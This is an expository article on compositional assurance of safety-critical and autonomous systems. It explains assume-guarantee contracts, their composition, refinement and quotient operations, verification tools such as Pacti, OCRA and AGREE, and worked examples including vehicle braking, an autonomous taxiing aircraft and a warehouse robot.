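# Compositional assurance of autonomous and safety-critical systems

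## What has to be shown, and why it is shown in parts

Compositional assurance is a method of arguing that a complex system is safe by using facts established separately about its components. For each component, engineers write a contract that states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. They show that each component meets its contract, then derive the safety of the whole system from the contracts together. Much of the recent work concerns autonomous systems, which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines as systems that make their own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. The method also suits older safety-critical systems, such as flight controls and reactor shutdown computers, whose failure could kill people or badly damage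 property or the environment.

### Proofs, tests, cases and certificates

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to check whether a description of a system satisfies a precisely written property. Louise Dennis gives a small example in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. A vehicle's decision program receives two yes-or-no signals, one for an obstacle and one for a path. One rule tells it to stop for an obstacle, and another tells it to follow a path. The property is that the program tries to stop whenever the obstacle signal is on. A tool called a model checker goes through all four combinations of the signals. If the programmer has mistakenly ranked the path rule above the stopping rule, the checker finds that the vehicle follows the path when both signals are on.

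Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and observing the result. A tester who tried the obstacle alone and then the path alone would see correct behaviour both times and miss the fault. As Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969, testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence (quoted in Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, 2025).

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calculates how far testing alone falls short for airliners. All the aircraft of one type together make about 10^8 to 10^9 flights of some 90 minutes each, so a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must occur no more than about once in 10^9 hours. After *n* hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about 50%. Even 50% confidence in 10^9 hours without a failure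 would therefore take 10^9 hours of testing, which is around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies tested at once. Less testing is needed when assessors have prior confidence in the software, which proofs can help provide. An assessor who is already 95% confident that the software contains no critical fault can conclude from *n* hours without a failure that about 10 × *n* more are likely to follow.

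In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) describes an assurance case as a claim that states the property to be shown, evidence about the system's design and construction, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. If the claim is that an aircraft function is safe, the argument might divide it into safety in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them, with analyses and test results as evidence for each. The argument would then also need the assumption that the aircraft has no other operating mode.

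Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, which they call a legal rather than a scientific assessment. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, agrees with a manufacturer on the rules a new airliner must satisfy and may add special conditions, as it did for the data networks of the Boeing 787. A developer can therefore have a correct proof without having a certificate. Azaiez and colleagues list the gap between what formal verification provides and what regulators expect as one of the obstacles to using formal verification on robots.

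### Components and their surroundings

A component is a part of the system with a defined boundary, and its environment is everything outside that boundary. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) describes the environment as what neither the system nor its implementor controls, and observes that no system will behave as intended if its environment is hostile enough. A route planner is a component that takes a map and a target and produces a list of waypoints. Its environment includes the terrain and the vision software that supplies the map, which may be another team's work.

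A learned component is one, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is an image classifier that labels camera frames "pedestrian" or "clear road".

For road vehicles, engineers define the outer limits of the environment as an operational design domain, or ODD. BSI's entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the definition from the engineering society SAE International, which is the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Defining these limits adds to what developers must show. Guidance from the University of York requires them to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold,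 and then reaches a safe state, perhaps by handing control to a driver. If developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions, they may have to narrow them.

### The right specification, and the real machine

Verifying a system means showing that it meets its specification, while validating it means showing that the specification is the right one. Suppose the specification of a delivery robot defines an obstacle as anything taller than 30 cm. The robot's program can satisfy that specification in every case, and the robot can still run over a sleeping cat. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Cliff Jones, one of the founders of the field, who wrote that proof can at most show that a program satisfies a formal specification. Whether the specification does anything useful, he added, is "not susceptible to mathematical argument". Experience in aviation supports his point. Rushby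 reported in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements that the software implemented.

The second limit of a proof is that it applies to a model, which may differ from the machine or the world. Dennis describes an experiment with a cruise control program that receives four yes-or-no signals, giving 16 combinations at every step: safe to accelerate, at the speed limit, driver braking, and driver accelerating. When the researchers let the signals arrive in any combination and any order, the model checker needed 4,906 states and 32 minutes 17 seconds to prove a property about braking. When they assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, the proof took 1,677 states and 8 minutes 22 seconds.

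Next they removed the feature that let the program override a driver who accelerated in an unsafe situation. The altered program violated the property in the unrestricted model but still satisfied it in the restricted one, which contained no such driver. Finally they ran the program in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at will. A runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds, flagged the broken assumption. The proof contained no mistake, but it did not cover a driver who accelerated in an unsafe situation.

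### Why engineers take the system apart

The cruise control was a single decision program. A whole vehicle also has perception, planning, braking and communication software, and its state combines the states of all these components, so the counts multiply. Suppose the perception software has 8 states, the planner 12, the brake controller 6 and the radio link 5. The vehicle then has 8 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 possible states. Two such vehicles on one road have 2,880², or 8,294,400, combined states, and three have about 24 billion. Real components have far more than a dozen states, and quantities such as speed vary continuously.

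Checking components separately means adding their state counts instead of multiplying them, as a combined check does. Each separate check still needs a model of the assumptions about the component's surroundings. If four states are enough for each model, the four checks cover at most 4 × (8 + 12 + 6 + 5) = 124 combinations. A second vehicle of the same design adds no new component to check, though it may well require a new assumption about the vehicle ahead.

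Grumberg and Long (1994) note in *Model Checking and Modular Verification* that the number of states generally grows exponentially with the number of processes running in parallel. Compact symbolic encodings had already allowed tools to verify some systems with 10^100 states or more, but many realistic problems still could not be verified, so they turned to the system's natural divisions.

Faster tools do not solve the problem of specifying learned components. Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can describe a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, so a proof of the whole system has no specification to check the network against. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2019) calls deep neural networks inherently unpredictable and says they lack the theory needed for strong guarantees. It proposes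 describing a network by a contract on its inputs and outputs, so that designers can reason about the components that work beside it. Azaiez and colleagues surveyed 181 papers on formal methods for autonomous robots, covering 2007 to 2024, and found that 130 used model checking but only 31 applied any formal method to a learned component.

A single verification tool may not be enough, even for conventional components. Dennis and her colleagues studied platoons, in which each vehicle automatically follows the one in front. The model checker that suited the vehicles' decision programs could not express limits on how long a joining manoeuvre takes. A second tool could, but only with a simplified version of those programs. The group had to verify the decision programs and the timing separately, then prove that the results combine.

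There are also commercial reasons to show assurance in parts. A carmaker that buys a radar or a braking unit may receive an interface description and test reports but not the source code, which the supplier regards as a trade secret. A contract lets the supplier state what the unit guarantees without revealing how it works. Even within one firm, the size of the job is a reason to divide it. Rushby considers it impractical for one person to develop and manage a large assurance case, and he warns that whoever defines a subclaim and whoever uses it must understand it in the same way.

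A whole-system test is evidence about the version tested. If a vehicle has 20 software components and each receives two updates a year on different days, a new version appears about every nine days, and earlier test results carry over only if someone can argue that the update does not matter. With contracts, the team that changed a component shows that the new version still meets the old contract, and the system-level derivation still holds. Grumberg and Long similarly object that, with some methods that build a reduced model of the entire system, changing one part forces engineers to redo much of the verification.

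Dennis's search-and-rescue rover shows what a division looks like in practice. The system property is that a rover in need of recharging will move to its charger. The researchers broke it into statements about separate programs:

- If the battery is low and the charger is not already the goal, the plan execution program sends a recharge message.
- On that message, the goal program makes the charger the target.
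- Every route that the route planner suggests contains the current target.
- Given a route to the charger, the plan execution program instructs the control system to follow it.

The researchers used a model checker for the decision programs and a different formal method for the planner. The example also shows that a proof can cover less than the contract it supports. The goal program's contract covers heat sources at any position, but the model checking covered only particular assumed positions.

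### Two traditions

Reasoning from assumptions and guarantees comes from work on programs that run at the same time and can interfere with one another. Methods from the 1970s involved proving the components of a finished program correct in isolation, then checking that the proofs did not interfere. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, considered this unacceptable for developing large programs, because the final check could expose a wrong assumption on which people had already built. He added two items to each component's specification. A rely-condition states what interference the developer may assume from other programs, and a guarantee-condition limits the interference the component itself may cause. Suppose two programs search different halves of a list for the first suitable entry and share a variable holding the earliest position found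 so far. Each guarantees never to increase that variable, so each can rely on the other not to. Jones acknowledged that his method did not yet handle deadlock, where programs wait for each other forever. Researchers are still extending the method, as in *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (2025).

Amir Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985) expresses the idea in compact notation. As Grumberg and Long explain it, ⟨φ⟩ M ⟨ψ⟩ means that whenever component M is part of a system satisfying φ, that system also satisfies ψ. If a second component M′ ensures φ without any assumption, then M and M′ running together ensure ψ. Let φ be "the radar reports every obstacle within 0.1 seconds" and ψ "the vehicle brakes within 0.3 seconds of an obstacle appearing". The radar team proves φ, the braking team proves ψ given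 φ, and neither needs the other's design. If the radar team must also assume something about the brakes, the reasoning becomes circular, and Abadi and Lamport show in *Composing Specifications* that such reasoning is valid only under certain conditions.

Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. By Rushby's account, the British nuclear industry used them from the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Two years later, an accident at the Flixborough chemical plant killed 28 people. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167. The inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should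 have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, though this does not show how much of the fall was due to safety cases.

These early cases were mostly narratives. In the late 1970s British engineers were considering an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers, and they found no good way to fit the computers into the narrative. So they required an explicit argument from evidence to goals, and others later devised graphical notations for such arguments.

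The two lines of work met partly through people who worked on both. Robin Bloomfield and Peter Froome, with help from Jones, wrote formal specifications for the protection systems of research reactors. They later founded Adelard, a firm that specialises in safety cases, and Jones sat on its early advisory board. The methods also fit together. In Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme, a safety case uses a proof as evidence for a claim such as "this source code satisfies this specification". A step that splits a claim about the system into claims about its components needs a separate justification that the claim distributes over the components. Assume-guarantee reasoning can supply that justification. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) builds on the same connection and makes confidence in a conclusion depend on the inference as well as on the premises.

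Regulators now also ask for safety cases for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach.

### The order of the work

A team building a compositional case first writes a contract for each component and proves that the contracts together imply the system property. It uses that proof to derive what the learned perception software must achieve, and it verifies any neural controller within the limits the rest of the proof allows. Some contracts will rest on proofs, others on tests or a supplier's assurances, so the team has to work out how much confidence this mix of evidence justifies. It installs monitors for the assumptions that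 could fail in operation, with a backup to take over if one does. The team puts all of this into an assurance case. Reviewers challenge the case, and the team keeps it up to date and finally submits it to the authority that decides whether the system may operate.

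## Writing contracts for the components

A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A is the assumption and G the guarantee. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) presents the standard theory, in which both are sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one possible history of all the system's variables, such as the speed, the true distance to an obstacle and the reported distance during one approach. A component M is the set of behaviours it allows. An environment is acceptable to the contract if all its behaviours lie in A. The component satisfies the contract if it delivers G in every acceptable environment, that is, if M ∩ A ⊆ G.

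A contract for a perception component might assume clear weather and guarantee a distance error of at most 2 m. If an obstacle is 50 m away on a clear day, a report of 51.5 m satisfies the contract and a report of 53 m breaks it. A report of 60 m in fog does not break it, because the contract assumes clear weather.

Behaviours outside A don't affect whether a component satisfies the contract, so theorists usually add all of them to G. This turns the guarantee into "if A, then G", and they call the result a saturated contract. The formulas below are for saturated contracts, with ¬ meaning "all behaviours outside".

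### A vehicle that has to stop

A vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and must stop with at least 5 m to spare. Its braking controller applies the brakes fully as soon as the reported distance falls to a threshold. The report may be wrong by 2 m, the brakes take effect 0.2 s later, and they slow the vehicle by at least 6 m/s². The threshold has to cover four distances:

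- braking: 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m
- travel during the delay: 20 × 0.2 = 4 m
- perception error: 2 m
- remaining margin: 5 m

The total is 44.3 m. The unrounded figure is 44.33 m, so a written requirement should use 44.4 m. The engineers divide the work among three components.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limiter | nothing | speed of at most 20 m/s |
| Perception | speed of at most 20 m/s; clear weather | reported distance within 2 m of the true distance |
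| Braking controller | speed of at most 20 m/s; reports within 2 m; dry road; stationary obstacle, in view from at least 42.4 m | vehicle stops with at least 5 m left |

The figure of 42.4 m is the true distance the vehicle needs for the delay, the braking and the margin, rounded up.

### Composition

The composition of two contracts is the contract of the system that engineers get by connecting the two components:

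C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

The system guarantees what both components guarantee. Its assumption is weaker than A₁ ∩ A₂, which would require the environment to provide everything that either component needs. The extra term, ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), contains the behaviours in which at least one component breaks its contract. Working components never produce these behaviours, so the environment does not have to exclude them. It only has to ensure that both assumptions hold whenever both components keep their contracts. Each component's guarantee can therefore satisfy part of the other's assumption.

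In the example, the speed limiter satisfies the assumption about speed, and perception satisfies the one about accurate reports. The remaining assumptions are clear weather, a dry road and a stationary obstacle that comes into view early enough. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the same formula for any finite number of contracts and describes the composition as the strongest contract that a system satisfies when each component meets its own.

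The limiter depends on nothing, perception depends on the limiter, and the controller depends on both. If the limiter also relied on accurate reports, the formula would discharge neither assumption, because a run at 25 m/s with a 3 m error would satisfy both contracts. Such circular reasoning needs the further conditions that Abadi and Lamport worked out.

### Refinement, conjunction and merging

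Contract C refines contract C′, written C ≤ C′, when A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′. C then assumes no more than C′ and guarantees no less, so a component built to C can replace one built to C′. A perception unit with an error of at most 1.5 m at speeds up to 30 m/s refines the contract in the table if its only other assumption is clear weather. A unit with an error of 0.5 m that works only up to 15 m/s does not refine it, although it is more accurate. To check a design, engineers verify that the composition of the component contracts refines the system contract.

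Two further operations combine contracts for one and the same component. The first is conjunction:

C₁ ∧ C₂ = (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂)

Suppose one contract promises an error of at most 2 m by day, and another promises at most 4 m at night with the headlights on. Their conjunction accepts either situation, and each guarantee applies when its own assumption holds. Merging requires both assumptions at once:

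C₁ • C₂ = (A₁ ∩ A₂, (G₁ ∩ G₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ A₂))

Merging suits requirements from different specialists. The optics team guarantees the 2 m accuracy in clear weather, and the electronics team guarantees a report every 0.05 s if the supply voltage is at least 11 V. The merged contract guarantees both when both conditions hold. If the voltage falls below 11 V on a clear day, the merged contract guarantees nothing, while the conjunction would still guarantee the accuracy.

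A contract is compatible if some environment can meet its assumption, so A must not be empty. It is consistent if some component can satisfy it, so G must not be empty. For a saturated contract, consistency is a weak test, because every behaviour outside A counts as part of G. Engineers therefore also check that A ∩ G is not empty, which means the assumption and the original guarantee can hold together. PyCASSE, a Python tool for contracts, has separate commands for checking compatibility, consistency and this third property, which its documentation calls feasibility (PyCASSE's *Assume-Guarantee (A/G) Contracts*).

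### The contract of a missing component

Suppose the manufacturer has already fixed the braking threshold at 42 m and will accept a margin of 3 m. It now has to tell a supplier how accurate the perception must be. The quotient answers this kind of question. If C is the system contract and C′ is the contract of the parts that already exist, then

C/C′ = (A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′))

The missing component may assume whatever the system assumes and whatever the existing parts guarantee. It must ensure the system's guarantee and everything the existing parts assume. The quotient is the most permissive contract that completes the system correctly, and a contract for the missing component does so exactly when it refines the quotient.

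Let *e* be the reported distance minus the true distance. With a threshold of 42 m, the vehicle stops with at least 42 − 4 − 33.33 − *e* = 4.67 − *e* metres left. A margin of 3 m therefore requires *e* ≤ 1.67 m. This rounds to 1.7 m, but a written requirement should round down to 1.6 m. Under the old margin of 5 m, the bound would have been −0.33 m, so perception would have had to understate every distance by at least 33 cm.

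The bound limits only how far perception can overstate the distance. If perception understates it, the vehicle brakes early, which is safe in this example. A supplier whose sensor errs by up to 2 m either way could subtract 0.4 m from every report, so that the error ranges from −2.4 m to +1.6 m. The sensor would then meet the quotient, though the vehicle would sometimes brake early. A contract that required accuracy "to within 1.6 m" would have ruled out that sensor.

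### Pacti

Pacti (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source Python tool that computes these operations for contracts of a restricted form. The user lists a component's inputs and outputs, then writes assumptions about the inputs only and guarantees about the inputs and outputs. In the first version, every assumption and guarantee had to be a linear inequality.

The braking example fits this form because the speed is fixed. The perception contract has the output *e* and the guarantee *e* ≤ 2. With the original threshold, the controller's contract has the input *e*, the output *s* for the distance left, the assumption *e* ≤ 2 and the guarantee *s* ≥ 7 − *e*. To compose the two, Pacti would eliminate *e*, which is internal to the system, and return *s* ≥ 5. For the quotient, it would start from *s* ≥ 4.67 − *e* and the target *s* ≥ 3, eliminate *s*, and return *e* ≤ 1.67. If the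 speed varied, the braking distance *v*²/12 would not be linear, and the user would have to bound it with linear inequalities.

The formulas above keep every internal variable and grow longer with each operation. Pacti is practical because it eliminates these variables, returning a contract containing only the inputs and outputs of the result. To do so, it may make a composition slightly looser than the exact one, or a quotient slightly stricter. Both changes are safe because a system that satisfies a contract also satisfies any looser one. Pacti does not compose two components if the assumptions of each depend on the other's outputs.

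The bounds can be pessimistic. For a small digital filter, Incer and colleagues computed a maximum error of 0.769 from the contracts, while trying every combination of inputs gave 0.688. Each contract allows for its own worst case, and the worst cases may never occur together. The 44.3 m threshold may be pessimistic for the same reason, because it assumes the largest error, the longest delay and the weakest braking all at once.

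Composing contracts can also reveal assumptions. In *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024), a small spacecraft approaching an asteroid has to send data to Earth, recharge, take observations and correct its course. The engineers wrote a contract for each task and composed them in sequence. Pacti derived that the battery must start with at least enough charge for the first task's worst-case consumption. For a sequence of 20 steps, it tested 20,000 combinations of spacecraft capabilities and operating requirements in just over four minutes and found 244 that worked. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses Pacti's composition to trace a system fault back to components.

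Linear inequalities cannot express "always" or "again and again". *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extended Pacti to a restricted temporal logic, in which a contract states what holds at the start, what holds at every step and what keeps recurring. Its example is an emergency-braking system with a supervisor that commands speeds and a vehicle component that follows them. When the supervisor has no traffic warning, it may command a speed in m/s as low as a tenth of the obstacle distance in metres, so 1.6 m/s at 16 m. The vehicle component assumes that any command to keep moving is at least 2 m/s. The composed contract therefore assumes that the no-warning condition occurs only when the obstacle is at least 20 m away, which neither component's contract had stated.

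The quotient also gave the condition that a replacement supervisor would have to satisfy. The commanded speed in m/s must not exceed the distance in metres minus 1.5, where 1 m is the required clearance and 0.5 m allows for the vehicle's tracking error over one second. The two computations together took less than a second. Larger problems can take much longer. In one family of tests, the time for one type of elimination rose from 0.06 s with two variables to 27 s with six and more than ten minutes with eight. The results are safe but often inexact. On random test problems, the method's stricter contracts matched the exact answer in 35.3% of non-trivial cases and its looser ones in 78.6%.

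### OCRA and AGREE

OCRA and AGREE solve a narrower problem. The designer supplies the system contract and the component contracts, and the tool checks whether the component contracts together refine the system contract. Rouquette and colleagues point out that Pacti instead computes the system contract explicitly, which helps an engineer see why a design fails and how much margin it has.

OCRA, developed by the Italian research institute FBK, uses contracts written in temporal logic, either in discrete steps or in a hybrid form that adds continuous quantities. According to FBK's *OCRA Language User Guide*, OCRA can also express real-time limits, so an engineer could write "full braking follows a command within 0.2 s" directly. Since FBK released version 2.0.0 in 2020, users have been able to make the number of subcomponents a parameter.

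AGREE attaches contracts to architecture models in AADL, a language for embedded real-time systems. Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) gives a simple example. One component assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output below twice the input, while the whole system must guarantee an output below 50 when its input is below 10. AGREE's contracts can refer to earlier steps as well as the current one. Its model checker uses *k*-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first *k* steps and that *k* correct steps in a row are always followed by another. Rockwell Collins' successor, Collins Aerospace (2025), lists the lack of commercially supported tools and the need for formal-methods skills among the obstacles. It is developing an AI assistant for AGREE called AGREE-Dog.

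### An aircraft that taxis by itself

A larger example shows how much work writing the contracts can take. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) models an aircraft that drives itself from a gate to the start of a runway. The aircraft must follow the centreline, stop before each hold-short line (a marking where aircraft wait for permission to proceed) and stay within speed and acceleration limits. One component chooses a route, another turns the route into a trajectory, a third steers along the trajectory, and a fourth estimates the aircraft's position.

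The contracts are split into two views. The protocol view, modelled in OCRA, covers the order of events. For example, the route component assumes that no new takeoff command arrives before the last one is complete, and guarantees that every command leads to a route. The functional view covers the data. Here the route component assumes a valid map with a path between the two points, and guarantees a connected route along that path. This view is written in first-order logic for a solver that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true at once.

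Each time they split a component into parts, they had to check that the parts' guarantees together implied the whole's guarantee. They also had to check that each part's assumption followed from the whole's assumption plus the other parts' guarantees. Finally, they had to state facts that engineers take for granted, such as that position errors add up. The requirement concerns the aircraft's true position, but the steering component uses an estimate, just as the braking controller uses a reported distance.

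They found no library of formal models for maps, paths and trajectories, so they had to build these from basic definitions. When a check fails, the solver reports the problem in its own encoding, which makes it hard to see which requirement to change. They also found no established method for joining the results of the two views. They kept the views' variables separate by hand, so their claim that the views fit together rests on an informal argument.

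Other gaps concern what contracts can express. A route with *n* hold-short lines has *n* + 1 segments, so the number of times the aircraft repeats the same manoeuvre depends on the route. Pinto and colleagues handled this by induction, showing that the contract holds with no hold-short line and still holds when one more is added, but they knew of no general method. A neural network that estimates position from camera images may satisfy its contract only with some probability, and their contracts could not express probabilities. Finally, the design assumed no unexpected obstacles. If obstacles were allowed, the aircraft could stop halfway along a trajectory, and the simple "trajectory done" signals would no longer be enough. The change could affect every component and force the team to redo the whole model, even though one purpose of contracts is to limit the effect of changes.

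### Common errors and how engineers notice them

**Assumptions that nothing can meet.** If an engineer merges a contract that assumes the headlights are on with one that assumes they are off, no environment can meet the merged assumption, so every component satisfies the contract, including one that does nothing. A compatibility check finds this immediately. More often, the assumption is reasonable but the neighbouring component does not meet it. Pacti reports such cases as "unsatisfiable in the given context". Incer and colleagues found one such case with two adding circuits connected in series. The first could produce 3.875 + 7.75 = 11.625, but the number format between them could only hold values below 8.

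A component meets its contract vacuously when the contract's assumption fails, so a test can pass without testing the guarantee. Suppose a contract assumes clear weather and a perception supplier reports 500 successful approaches, 480 of them in fog. Only the other 20 are evidence about the contract. Recording whether the assumption held during each test exposes these cases. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) did this for a simulated warehouse robot in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*. Their program counts a failed guarantee as a violation only if the assumption had held up to that moment. If the assumption had already failed, it marks the verdict as vacuous.

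They also checked that some behaviour satisfies both the assumption and the guarantee, but that does not prove that anyone can build the component. For instance, the robot's localisation software assumes that the robot turns no faster than 1.0 rad/s during the two seconds before any stop. A controller that cannot foresee its stops can satisfy this assumption only by keeping the robot within that limit at all times. They showed that their requirement was achievable by writing a controller that met it.

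An inequality such as *v* ≤ 20 does not specify a unit. If the braking controller treated 20 m/s as 20 km/h, it would calculate a braking distance of 2.6 m instead of 33.3 m, and a proof that uses both figures as plain numbers would not reveal the mistake. Damera and colleagues put the unit into each variable's name, as in "commandSpeedMps" for metres per second. Checking units in the architecture model serves the same purpose.

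Timing errors arise when two teams measure time from different events. In the braking example, suppose the 0.2 s runs from the arrival of a report, but reports arrive only every 0.1 s. The vehicle can then travel another 2 m past the threshold before the next report reaches the controller, which reduces the margin from 5 m to 3 m. The warehouse study avoids this by listing every source of delay. The robot must stay at least 0.40 m from a worker. The requirement adds 0.30 m for perception error, 0.04 m for two small tolerances, the distance the robot may have moved since the observation, and 1.5 m/s times the sum of the observation's age and the time to the next control step. At the robot's top speed of 0.5 m/s, with an observation 0.40 s old and 0.05 s to the next step, the reported distance must be at least 1.64 m.

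Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to notice, because a check covers only what somebody has written. Damera and colleagues studied one common form, in which a component's requirement omits what its neighbours need from it. They held all of the robot's components fixed except the controller that sets its speed and turning rate. The perception software works only if the robot turns at no more than 0.8 rad/s while a person is in view, because at higher rates the camera image and the laser scan no longer line up. A requirement that described only the mission, reaching a dock without coming too close to the worker, omitted this limit and did not allow for errors in the reports. The quotient included the limit automatically, because it requires the missing component to make its neighbours' assumptions hold.

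From a menu of 384 possible designs, the mission-only requirement admitted 112, of which 88 broke the system requirement when the other components performed at the limits of their contracts. The requirement derived from the quotient admitted 12, all of them safe. It was stricter than necessary, because it rejected at least 12 of the 24 safe designs that the mission-only requirement admitted.

Ordinary testing did not expose the difference. A language model, asked to choose a design under the mission-only requirement, picked one of the 88 in 3 of 20 attempts. In the full simulation, one of these designs kept its distance in all 30 standard runs. But in a setting the researchers had searched for, with the other components close to their limits, it came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once to within 0.14 m. Unit tests with idealised neighbours cannot reveal such a fault, because an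 idealised neighbour delivers exact reports whatever the controller does. The quotient, however, can pass on only the assumptions that the neighbours' contracts state, so if the perception team had not written down the turning limit, the derived requirement would have omitted it too.

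## Proving a system property from component properties

After writing its contracts, a team must still prove that together they imply the desired system property. The proof rules use Pnueli's triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means that any system containing component M satisfies P if it satisfies A. If A is "true", M needs no assumption.

### The basic rule

The radar and braking teams in the earlier example used the simplest rule for two components. Its premises are ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, and its conclusion is ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

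In their paper on deep learning components, Păsăreanu and colleagues apply this reasoning to a car that must stop within 3 seconds when a traffic light is red. M₁ is the braking system and the vehicle, and M₂ is a neural network that classifies camera images. The assumption A is that the network reports "red" whenever the light is red. The first premise then concerns only braking, and the second only the network. Their method establishes the second premise for images in certain regions around known examples, so the conclusion covers a red light only if its image falls in one of those regions.

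To see why the rule is valid, suppose that M₁ and M₂ together violate P in some run. M₂'s part in that run is one of M₂'s own behaviours, so A allows it by the second premise. But then M₁ has violated P in an environment that A allows, which contradicts the first premise.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) gives this proof for communicating programs and also proves the converse, that if the system satisfies P, some assumption A makes both premises true. This holds because A can be M₂ itself, but that choice saves no work, since checking M₁ together with M₂ amounts to checking the whole system. The rule saves work only when a much simpler A is enough.

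### When each component relies on the other

The basic rule requires one component that meets its guarantee unconditionally, but often neither does. For example, suppose two components with outputs *x* and *y* each copy the other's output, and the property to prove is that both outputs are always 0. The first component satisfies the contract "if *y* is always 0, then *x* is always 0", and the second satisfies the same contract with *x* and *y* swapped. Whether the property follows from these contracts depends on timing.

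Suppose each of two components outputs 0 at step 0 and afterwards outputs whatever the other produced one step earlier. If both outputs are 0 at step *t*, then both are 0 at step *t* + 1, because each component copies a 0. By induction, both outputs are 0 at every step.

Without the delay, *x* = *y* at every step, and both outputs can be 1 all the time. Each component still copies correctly. Each also satisfies its contract, because the contract's assumption is false, but the conclusion drawn from the two contracts is wrong.

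One delay in the loop is enough for a proof by induction over steps. If *x* copies *y* immediately, and *y* starts at 0 and copies *x* one step later, then *y* = 0 at step 0 makes *x* = 0 at step 0, which makes *y* = 0 at step 1, and so on.

The same reasoning repairs the circular version of the braking example, in which the speed limiter relies on accurate distance reports and perception relies on a speed of at most 20 m/s. A run at 25 m/s with a 3 m error satisfied both contracts. Suppose instead that the limiter keeps the speed within 20 m/s in each control cycle if all earlier reports were accurate, and that the vehicle starts from rest in clear weather. If the vehicle ever exceeds the limit or perception ever gives an inaccurate report, there is a first cycle in which one of these happens. All reports before that cycle were accurate, so if the speed is too high, the limiter violated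 its contract. If the speed is within the limit but the report is inaccurate, perception violated its contract. Neither failure can therefore happen while both components satisfy their contracts.

This argument works because "the speed never exceeds 20 m/s" is a safety property, meaning that any run that violates it does so at a definite moment. Violations of liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually, have no such moment. For example, each of the two delayed copiers satisfies the contract "if the other's output eventually becomes 1, so does mine", yet *x* and *y* both start at 0 and stay there forever. Two driverless cars at a crossing have the same problem if each waits for the other to go first. Adding a deadline exposes the gap in the reasoning, because even if each car is guaranteed to move within 2 seconds of the other, nobody can calculate a time by which either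 will move.

For safety properties, a circular argument is sound under these conditions:

- The guarantees hold at the start, without help from any other component.
- Every loop of assumptions contains at least one delay, so that some guarantee in the loop depends only on what happened earlier.
- The steps cover all of time. If the delays shrank from 1/2 s to 1/4 s to 1/8 s and so on, the induction would never get past the first second.

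Some components have the delay built in. In a Moore machine, a standard model of digital hardware, the output depends only on the stored state, and the current input affects only the next state. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) uses this to split a safety contract into two implications: if the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee, and if the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe too.

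"Eventually" properties need a different argument, which must show that the waiting ends. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes several approaches. Pnueli used well-founded induction, where each promise may rely only on promises ranked below it and the ranks cannot descend forever. Stark gave a rule for sets of promises that do not depend on each other in a circle, and McMillan gave one that permits circular reasoning. At the crossing, a rule that the car on the right goes first provides the missing ranking, provided that cars do not arrive from all four sides at once.

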